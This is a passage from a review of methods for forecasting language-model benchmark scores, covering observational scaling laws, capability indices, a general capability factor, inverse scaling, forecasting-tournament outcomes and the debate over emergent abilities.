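For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted their law to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model. They tested it on 30 held-out models, the largest of which was trained with 75 times as much compute as that Llama 2 model. The tasks included four known for abrupt improvement, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, and GSM8K with and without written-out reasoning. Forecasts from the three components were much more accurate than forecasts from compute or model size.

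However, a cut-off in compute doesn't separate weak models from strong ones very cleanly. BLOOM was above the cut-off and so was held out, though it scored only 31% on MMLU. A Qwen1.5 model with a seventh of BLOOM's compute scored 57% and was in the fitting set. Some of the 30 forecasts were therefore easier than their distance in compute suggests. The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they held out the models that scored best on the target task. They varied the cut-off on four tasks, both when holding out models by compute and when holding them out by score, and the components predicted much better than compute in seven of the eight comparisons.

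Compute sometimes predicted scores reasonably well. It did so for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, possibly because averaging over many tasks smooths out the differences between model families.

The best-known result concerns agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, for instance by using a web browser or a database. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of models on each. This meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They accurately predicted the held-out models' scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. An ordinary scaling law couldn't have predicted GPT-4's scores, because nobody outside OpenAI knew its training compute. Programming ability, as measured by HumanEval, had the most weight in the predictions.

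This result is useful, but it rests on only one or two held-out models. When the researchers instead held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low. GPT-4 also already existed, and the forecast used its scores on ordinary benchmarks, including 86% on MMLU.

The preregistered forecasts had the same form. Ruan and colleagues had registered formulas for turning ordinary benchmark scores into target scores, then applied them to the ordinary scores of the 20 newer models, which came from eight families and included the largest Llama 3.1 model. The forecasts mostly held up. Those for GSM8K without written-out reasoning were "a bit off", in the researchers' words, but still better than forecasts from compute. The researchers had chosen three components partly because three worked best in their back-tests, so it matters that the new models couldn't have influenced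 that choice.

An observational law of this kind is therefore good at predicting scores on a new test, or one that takes a lot of compute to run, from scores on tests that take less. It can also reduce the number of models that need testing, since 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves for GSM8K as all 47, while 20 chosen at random did much worse. A developer deciding whether to train a model has a different problem, because that model has no scores yet to predict from.

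### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, address this problem. They too assume that a few skills lie behind all benchmark scores, but they estimate each skill from model size and training data:

skill = a_f + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. Each skill has its own b₁, b₂ and b₃, which are the same for every family. Only a_f differs between families, and it represents how efficiently a developer turns size and data into that skill. The researchers then combine the skills for each benchmark, pass the result through an S-shaped curve and allow for guessing.

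Because only a_f is specific to a family, one model is enough to estimate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared slopes imply a reasoning skill of 1.0 for a developer's existing small model and 1.8 for the large one it plans to train. If the small model's scores imply a skill of 1.3 instead, a_f is 0.3, and the forecast for the large model is 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They hid all but the smallest model in a family and predicted the scores of the larger models. *Sloth* often beat forecasts based on compute, and its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that fitted every benchmark separately. Assuming that a few skills explain all 12 benchmarks therefore does little to reduce accuracy.

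In the version with three skills, the researchers call them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and acknowledge that these names are their own interpretation. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge depended on both size and the amount of training text. Instruction following is based largely on a single benchmark, and it no longer appears as a clear skill when the researchers fit four skills instead of three.

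The riskiest assumption is that all families improve with scale at the same rate. Ruan and colleagues' equations let the rate differ, but estimating it takes several models per family. If the rate is shared, the forecast for a family's large model includes the full advantage of its small one. Such a forecast would have been inaccurate when Meta added GSM8K's training problems to its training data, which helped its small model far more than its largest. Most forecasts also need at least one model from the family, so a new developer's first model is harder to predict.

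### One number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simplify further and give each model a single ability. They borrow the idea from the statistics of human exams, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A large s means scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

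Ho and colleagues estimated all of these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is under a fifth of the possible combinations, but it is enough because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on A and B and another on B and C, their shared results on B allow A and C to be compared. The estimates use no information about compute or dates.

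On the resulting scale, GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-4o 33% and GPT-5 88%. A forecast extends the trend in ability, then converts the result into a score. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The conversion is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where almost all models score near zero. The researchers think this makes the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks too high.

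Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Scores can shift slightly when new data arrive, even for models that nobody has retested.

A single ability estimate predicts performance outside the benchmarks used to produce it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

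Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the size of a step depends on the statistical model, as it does with IQ. The objection is right about the size of steps, because stretching the upper half of the scale and adjusting every benchmark's curve to match would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The spacing of the scale matters little for ranking models, but claims that progress has sped up or slowed down depend on it.

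### How much does one number capture?

Studies of newer models also find evidence for a general capability factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model run at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. It found that the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance.

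Zhu also reports 74.5% from factor analysis, a related method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test. That figure is a share of the variation the benchmarks have in common, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The results are also less independent than they look, because both 2026 studies use scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Ruan and colleagues took most of their scores from an older public leaderboard.

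Some of the remaining 20% or so is systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their ability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and often worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is named after what remains in the scores once the general dimension is removed.

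Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that the pattern has held for most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Epoch now publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. For a buyer who wants a programming assistant, the software index is more useful than the general one.

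Some tests are almost unrelated to the general factor. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, a model sees a grid of shapes and has to choose the shape that completes the pattern. Scores correlated at just 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. These correlations come from ten models at most, and only six for ARC-AGI 2, so the exact values are unreliable.

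A single scale fits even less well when people take the tests too. Most people find such puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Versions of the index with four axes can represent both patterns and predict left-out scores better than one axis. But scores fill only about 6% of the enlarged table of models, people and benchmarks, and different runs of the same analysis produced different axes until the modellers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a series tends to improve on the last.

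More complete data make extra dimensions easier to use. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models on the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method estimates a general ability and several others for each model. From a new model's answers to just 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 points, and did better than a method with one ability. The researchers chose the new models at random, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on models stronger than any in the sample.

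### A shared factor does not make a test valid

High correlations between benchmarks make forecasting easier, but they can't show what a benchmark measures. Zhu looked at four benchmarks meant to represent paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks. If these benchmarks measure something that exam-style tests miss, they might form a separate factor.

After adjusting for release date, Zhu compared the data with random tables of the same size and found evidence for only one factor. He also predicted each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven in the set. With linear models, a simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, but with decision trees the three factors did worse than the average. The small gain with linear models was about as large for the other eight benchmarks,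 so it doesn't show that the work-related benchmarks are special.

These results are compatible, because a dimension can be too weak to show up as a factor among 96 configurations and still improve predictions a little. But both tests use only scores from the same leaderboard. If GDPval scores rise along with exam scores, GDPval may be a good measure of professional work, or it may mostly measure whatever makes models good at exams. To find out, someone has to compare GDPval scores with the results of actual work.

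### What produces the general factor?

Much of the correlation between benchmarks could come from mixing old and new models. Suppose three generations of models average 20%, 50% and 80% on each of two unrelated tests. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the other. When all three generations are pooled, the correlation between the tests is 0.96. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a similar warning about sparse data that span many years.

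Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no drop at all. He also describes earlier work by Kearns, in which removing the effect of scale from scores on an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Time and scale therefore probably explain part of the factor, but a substantial part remains.

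The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate how similar tests are, because people who study the factor generally use popular tests with clear right answers and have to leave out tests that few models have taken. But the correlation isn't confined to near-duplicates. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category.

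TruthfulQA, one of Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks, is an exception. It asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and it is the closest of the eight to a test of honesty. In the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same amount of text, HellaSwag scores rose from 27% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, while TruthfulQA scores fell from 48% to 33%. In the Qwen1.5 family, TruthfulQA scores rose with size. The three components can still account for 97% of the variance in the whole table, because TruthfulQA scores cover a narrow range and so contribute little to the total. A high percentage for the whole table therefore doesn't guarantee that the components predict every test in it.

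Shared training practice is the remaining explanation. Most developers train on broad mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, and improve the whole mixture from one model to the next, which would help explain why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together within a family. Developers also watch the same benchmarks. When a developer departs from the usual mixture, scores can move in opposite directions. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code. Ruan and colleagues' figures show that this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 13% to 34% and lowered its MMLU score from 44% to 31%.

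This is better evidence than any correlation, because Meta changed the training of an existing model and the scores diverged. The general factor can't be a fixed property of language models if a developer can so easily stop scores from moving together. There may well also be abilities that help with almost every test, such as understanding the question, and leaderboard data can't separate these from the effects of similar training. Forecasters face much the same risk either way, because the curves work for new models whose strengths go together as they did in older models, and a developer can change that in a single release by concentrating on one kind of task.

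## How accurate are the forecasts, and what breaks them?

Several of the forecasts described so far missed by only two or three percentage points, but the researchers had usually kept the training recipe fixed, and some had left out tests on which their small models did not improve steadily. Errors tend to be larger when forecasters don't filter the tests, or when they try to predict the best score anyone will reach by a certain date.

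### Averages and single tasks

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) reports an early set of systematic back-tests. Owen used 11 model designs at 36 sizes, with training compute that ranged over a factor of about 100,000. He estimated each model's loss from a scaling law, then converted it to the smallest amount of compute that could have produced that loss, which puts over-trained models on the same scale as the others. He then fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the scores of the stronger models.

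Forecasts of average scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU had a mean error of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew gradually for larger increases. Forecasts for single BIG-Bench tasks were less reliable. More than half had errors below 10%, but very large misses were much more common than you would expect from the typical error, especially on multiple-choice tasks. These forecasts still did better than predicting each task's average score.

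Averaging lets errors on different tasks offset each other, as in Gadre and colleagues' forecasts, but it helps less when the tasks share some of the error. If forecasts for single tasks are typically off by 10 points and the errors are independent, the average over 25 tasks will typically be off by only 10/√25 = 2 points. In practice, some of the error affects every task, for example when a new model has better training data than its predecessors, and averaging can't remove it. If the shared error is typically 4 points and the independent error 9.2, a single-task forecast is still off by about 10 points, but the average over 25 tasks is off by √(4² + 9.2²/25) ≈ 4.4. Using 100 tasks would only lower this to 4.1.

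An accurate forecast of the average score is also little help to someone worried about one ability, such as finding security holes in software. That person needs a forecast for the single task, and those forecasts occasionally have very large errors.

Owen also found that forecasting a benchmark score requires models to have already made some progress on it. Van Adrichem and colleagues later addressed this problem by giving hints to small models.

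### Regular scaling in 18 of 46 tasks

Gadre and colleagues made their successful forecasts on 17 tasks, which they had picked from a pool of 46. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the whole pool. They looked at whether each task's score followed a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, much like the one in Gadre and colleagues' own formula. Only 18 tasks did, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

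- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: the score has no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, so an S-shaped curve fits it better than a straight line.

The 39% figure makes forecasting look a little worse than it is. Many forecasters use S-shaped curves and would count some of the breakthrough tasks as successes. The largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may look trendless because every model was too weak for them. Lourie and colleagues also classified the shapes of the curves rather than measuring how large the forecast errors would have been. But their main point stands, since the pool included well-known tests such as BoolQ and HellaSwag, and good results on 17 selected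 tasks don't show that tasks in general are predictable.

Lourie and colleagues' second criticism is that a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. They compared models trained on one text collection, C4, with models trained on another, RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups had about the same HellaSwag score at any given loss. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

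This is probably because a model can get better at predicting code without learning anything more about everyday scenes. It is a serious problem for a developer who wants to use such curves to choose between text collections, but it matters less for forecasting a larger model trained on the same collection, as long as the developer measures every model's loss on the same text.

Small differences in the test can matter just as much. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that both Gadre and colleagues and a second project, DataDecide, had used. On CommonsenseQA, scores in DataDecide followed a clean curve as the loss improved, while those in Gadre and colleagues' work changed direction. The two projects had used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend because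 their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues excluded Social IQa after finding that Gadre and colleagues had run at least some of their experiments with testing software that had a wrong answer key for it.

### Trends that reverse

Inverse scaling, where scores fall as models get larger, is hard to forecast mainly because the decline often stops or reverses in still larger models. A steady decline would be no harder to forecast than a steady improvement.

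McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They tested the entries on several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and the pattern appeared in more than one developer's models.

One of the winners was "hindsight neglect", in which the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. The prompt starts with several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that has learned from the examples to judge by the outcome will get it wrong.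 Larger models probably did worse because they were better at picking up this misleading pattern.

OpenAI then reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. Extending the earlier curve would have predicted a worse score. But on another winning task, which asks the model to copy sentences exactly, including their mistakes, McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting a misspelling it should have copied.

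Such reversals turned out to be common. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on 6 of the 11 winning tasks fell as models grew, then rose again in large enough models. With a single worked example in the prompt, scores on all the tasks either followed this U shape or stayed flat. Trends can also turn the other way, as McKenzie and colleagues found on a task that tests whether a model ignores instructions planted in its input, where larger models improved at first and then got worse. In all these cases, extrapolating from small models would have predicted the wrong direction of change as well as the wrong amount.

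### Better measurements and learned forecasters

The critics' evidence that a different prompt or number of answers can spoil a trend also suggests a partial remedy, since such changes can produce a clean trend too. Krajewski and colleagues got their average error of about 2 points partly by correcting for guessing and leaving out runs that scored near chance. But choosing the test format with the smoothest curve carries the same risk as choosing the best of several formulas.

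Lourie, Hu and Cho have since worked with two colleagues on a different remedy, the forecasting network NeuNeu from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained it on 144 DataDecide training runs. NeuNeu takes a model's scores from the first fifth of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

NeuNeu's average error was a little over half that of logistic curves, even though the logistic curves used the model's true later loss, which a real forecast would also have to predict. The advantage varied a lot by task. On HellaSwag, NeuNeu was off by 0.5 points and the logistic curve by 4.0. On BoolQ, even a flexible method like NeuNeu was off by 5.3 points, not much better than the logistic curve's 6.5 or the 7.0 from simply guessing the average BoolQ score in the training data.

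About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the logistic curve with a network that uses the model's earlier scores, and the rest came from the detailed text probabilities. This makes sense because a single logistic curve per task predicts the same score for every model with the same loss, while a model's early scores show whether it is unusually good or bad at the task. The gap between the two methods was largest on unfamiliar models. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on two outside families, one of them with a different kind of architecture, as on new runs of familiar models.

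NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. Few forecasts of benchmark scores come with uncertainty estimates this well tested. A developer could use NeuNeu to decide whether to continue a run, and it picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. Its main limitation is that training must already have begun, so a developer can't use it to predict the scores of a model ten times larger than any they have started to train. The researchers also tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, so it may work less well on tests where the model writes code or long solutions.

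### What can a given amount of compute achieve?

Most of these results concern base models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead estimate the scores developers can reach after good post-training. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others.

Models built on the same base can have very different scores, so an average would mostly reflect how many people had post-trained them badly. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with the same base-model compute exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve with a penalty 49 times as large for a model above the curve as for one the same distance below it, so the curve lies near the top of the data.

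They could have used the highest score at each level of compute, but that score tends to rise with the number of models tested, and one unusual model can determine it. For example, one version of Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version scored 36%. The higher-scoring version has "Benchmaxx" in its name, and its developer may have trained it on the test.

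To check the curves over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period scored below it. If nothing had changed, the answer should have been 98%. The table gives the score they estimate a well post-trained model can reach with 10²⁴ FLOP, and whether the curves held up:

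| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 70.0% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Some movement |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it rose |

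"Stable" means that the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because at the lower limit of 96%, 4% of models would have beaten the curve instead of the expected 2%, and it doesn't measure by how much. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The test also covered only about three months at a time and only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it tested forecasts over time but not forecasts for larger models.

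Zhang and colleagues' own evaluations test the forecasts over a longer period, with models released up to March 2026. The best scores of these newer models generally stayed below the old curves, with mathematics again the main exception. So for several kinds of test, compute was a fairly reliable guide to the highest score a developer could expect from an openly released model, even as post-training methods changed.

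### What a new recipe does

A compute-based law predicts scores that are too low when developers find a better way to train. Suppose a benchmark score is a logistic function of z, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to z. If a new training recipe also adds 1 to z for every model, it raises scores as much as ten times the compute would, and a model with a predicted score of 50% will actually score 73%. Forecasters can correct this error fairly easily by testing one or two models trained with the new recipe and shifting the whole curve to match.

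A recipe that helps large models more than small ones also changes the slope, so the old results are a poor guide to how much a larger model will gain. Something like this happened in mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues found that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose mainly among models with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement at the lower end. In a separate analysis by model size, they found that the advantage of a larger model had roughly tripled on the logistic scale.

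In the same analysis, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, although the MMLU-Pro curve was one of the stable ones. The scores probably rose because developers now train models of a given size on much more text, so a 13-billion-parameter model takes more compute to train than it used to.

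Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the score attainable with the same compute. Their method would detect this only after too many new models had scored above the curve, so it can help keep a forecast up to date but can't predict the change in advance.

### Forecasts for a particular date

A forecast of benchmark scores at a future date has to account for new training methods as well as more compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's release date as its starting point. Release date is a proxy for both factors, since later models usually have more compute and better methods.

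One study compared six ways of forecasting the best models' scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The most accurate method predicted general capability from release date, then used that to predict a benchmark score. Its typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 8.2 points. The second most accurate method had an error of 9.5 points and replaced the capability measure with Elo ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers. Predicting scores directly from compute had an error of 11.9 points. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

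Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They used the Elo method because ratings were available for almost every leading model. They made separate forecasts for a simple setup and the best available one, since the software around a model greatly affects its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

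In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. The table compares the median survey answer and Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for the same period with the outcomes reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts assume the best available setup, except on RE-Bench, where their only forecast assumes little effort to get the most out of the model.

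| Benchmark | Score given to respondents as a starting point | Survey median | Elo-based forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

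On RE-Bench, a score of 1 represents the experts' reference solution. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey medians did well for a year of rapid progress. They were off by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 40.

Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents had reasoned sensibly that scores usually climb quickly through the steep part of an S-curve, but they seem to have expected the climb to continue too close to the top. Pimpale and colleagues' curve assumed an eventual ceiling of 100%, but Epoch AI found that only 87% of the problems had been solved by any of the models it had run.

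Both Cybench forecasts were too low. Some respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, and many did not extend the existing trend. Binksmith and colleagues also told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but its accuracy owes a lot to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3, one of the new models trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 24%. This was higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement, when they could take o3's score into account.

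Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low for the same reason, since they had fitted them mostly to models from before this change. The forecasts did turn out too low for Cybench and RE-Bench. They had expected the best RE-Bench score to reach 1 around December 2026, but it passed 1 a year earlier. Some of the difference may arise because the observed score covers only five of the seven tasks.

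### Too low or too high?

Older forecasts were mostly too low. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) took part in a tournament that included questions on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on average, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred a 9.7% probability, and experts gave it 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

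The 2025 forecasts erred in both directions, and people who expected very rapid progress sometimes overestimated it. Two of the AI Futures Project's staff did worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted faster progress than occurred. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI development. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her forecast of AI companies' revenue much too low.

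In early 2026 the errors were again mostly underestimates. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best measured result at the time was about 5 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that two sets of new models in a row did better than its author expected.

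A larger survey in April and May, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), had the same problem. It asked how long a task models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the general public's was 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

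These task lengths have become hard to measure, which makes the forecasts hard to judge. METR's test set contained only 19 software tasks that take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated Opus 4.6's task length at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model may therefore have barely improved on the previous best of about 5 hours, or may already have passed the 24 hours Cotra had forecast for the end of the year.

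Changes to a benchmark can cause forecast errors too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven AI systems' results on two versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, results on the new version rose 1.2 times as steeply as results on the old one, so a tenfold increase on the old version corresponds to about a sixteenfold increase on the new one. A forecaster who predicted the old trend perfectly would seem too cautious when judged against the new version.

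## Do sudden jumps in ability make scores unpredictable?

Most of the methods covered so far extend a trend, so they need small models that have already made some progress on the test. On some tests there seems to be no trend to extend, because every small model scores about as well as chance and the large ones score much better. Researchers call this emergence. If it is common, a developer could train a large model and find that it can do things nobody expected, some of them dangerous.

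*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of apparent examples of sudden jumps in ability. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better.

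Scores that stay at chance as models grow can still improve at a larger scale. This happened on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the design changes they had suggested.

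Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models could not have predicted these abilities. But they thought the scale at which an ability appears could vary. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, did not.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that a model gets credit only if every step is right, and that mistakes on different steps are independent:

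| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's error rate on each step falls steadily, roughly halving from one row to the next, but the score starts near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 200 such problems, the weakest model would have an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero, which would hide its progress up to that point.

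The same reasoning gives a formula. If the loss on each token falls with model size N as (c/N)^a, the probability of getting a token right is e^(−(c/N)^a). For an answer that is L tokens long, this gives

Accuracy ≈ e^(−L·(c/N)^a), so −log(Accuracy) ≈ L·(c/N)^a

The second version is an ordinary power law, with the same form as the direct formula Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. A jump of this kind is therefore easy to forecast, as long as the forecaster can measure the small models' tiny scores.

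Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although mistakes on different tokens aren't really independent.

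"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps on a hand-labelled list appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share would be high anyway if most tasks used those two rules, so the paper's rescoring of the same models' answers is more informative. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

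Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores were flat. But they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also thought that a lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps occur even on tests where the model only has to choose an answer.

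People in this debate often conflate three claims: that ability improves smoothly with scale, that researchers can forecast a score using only models that are still at chance, and that they can forecast when the score will start to rise. The GPT-3 experiments are good evidence that ability at arithmetic improves smoothly. They don't show that anyone could have forecast the exact-match score. That score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also say that some emergent abilities may be real.

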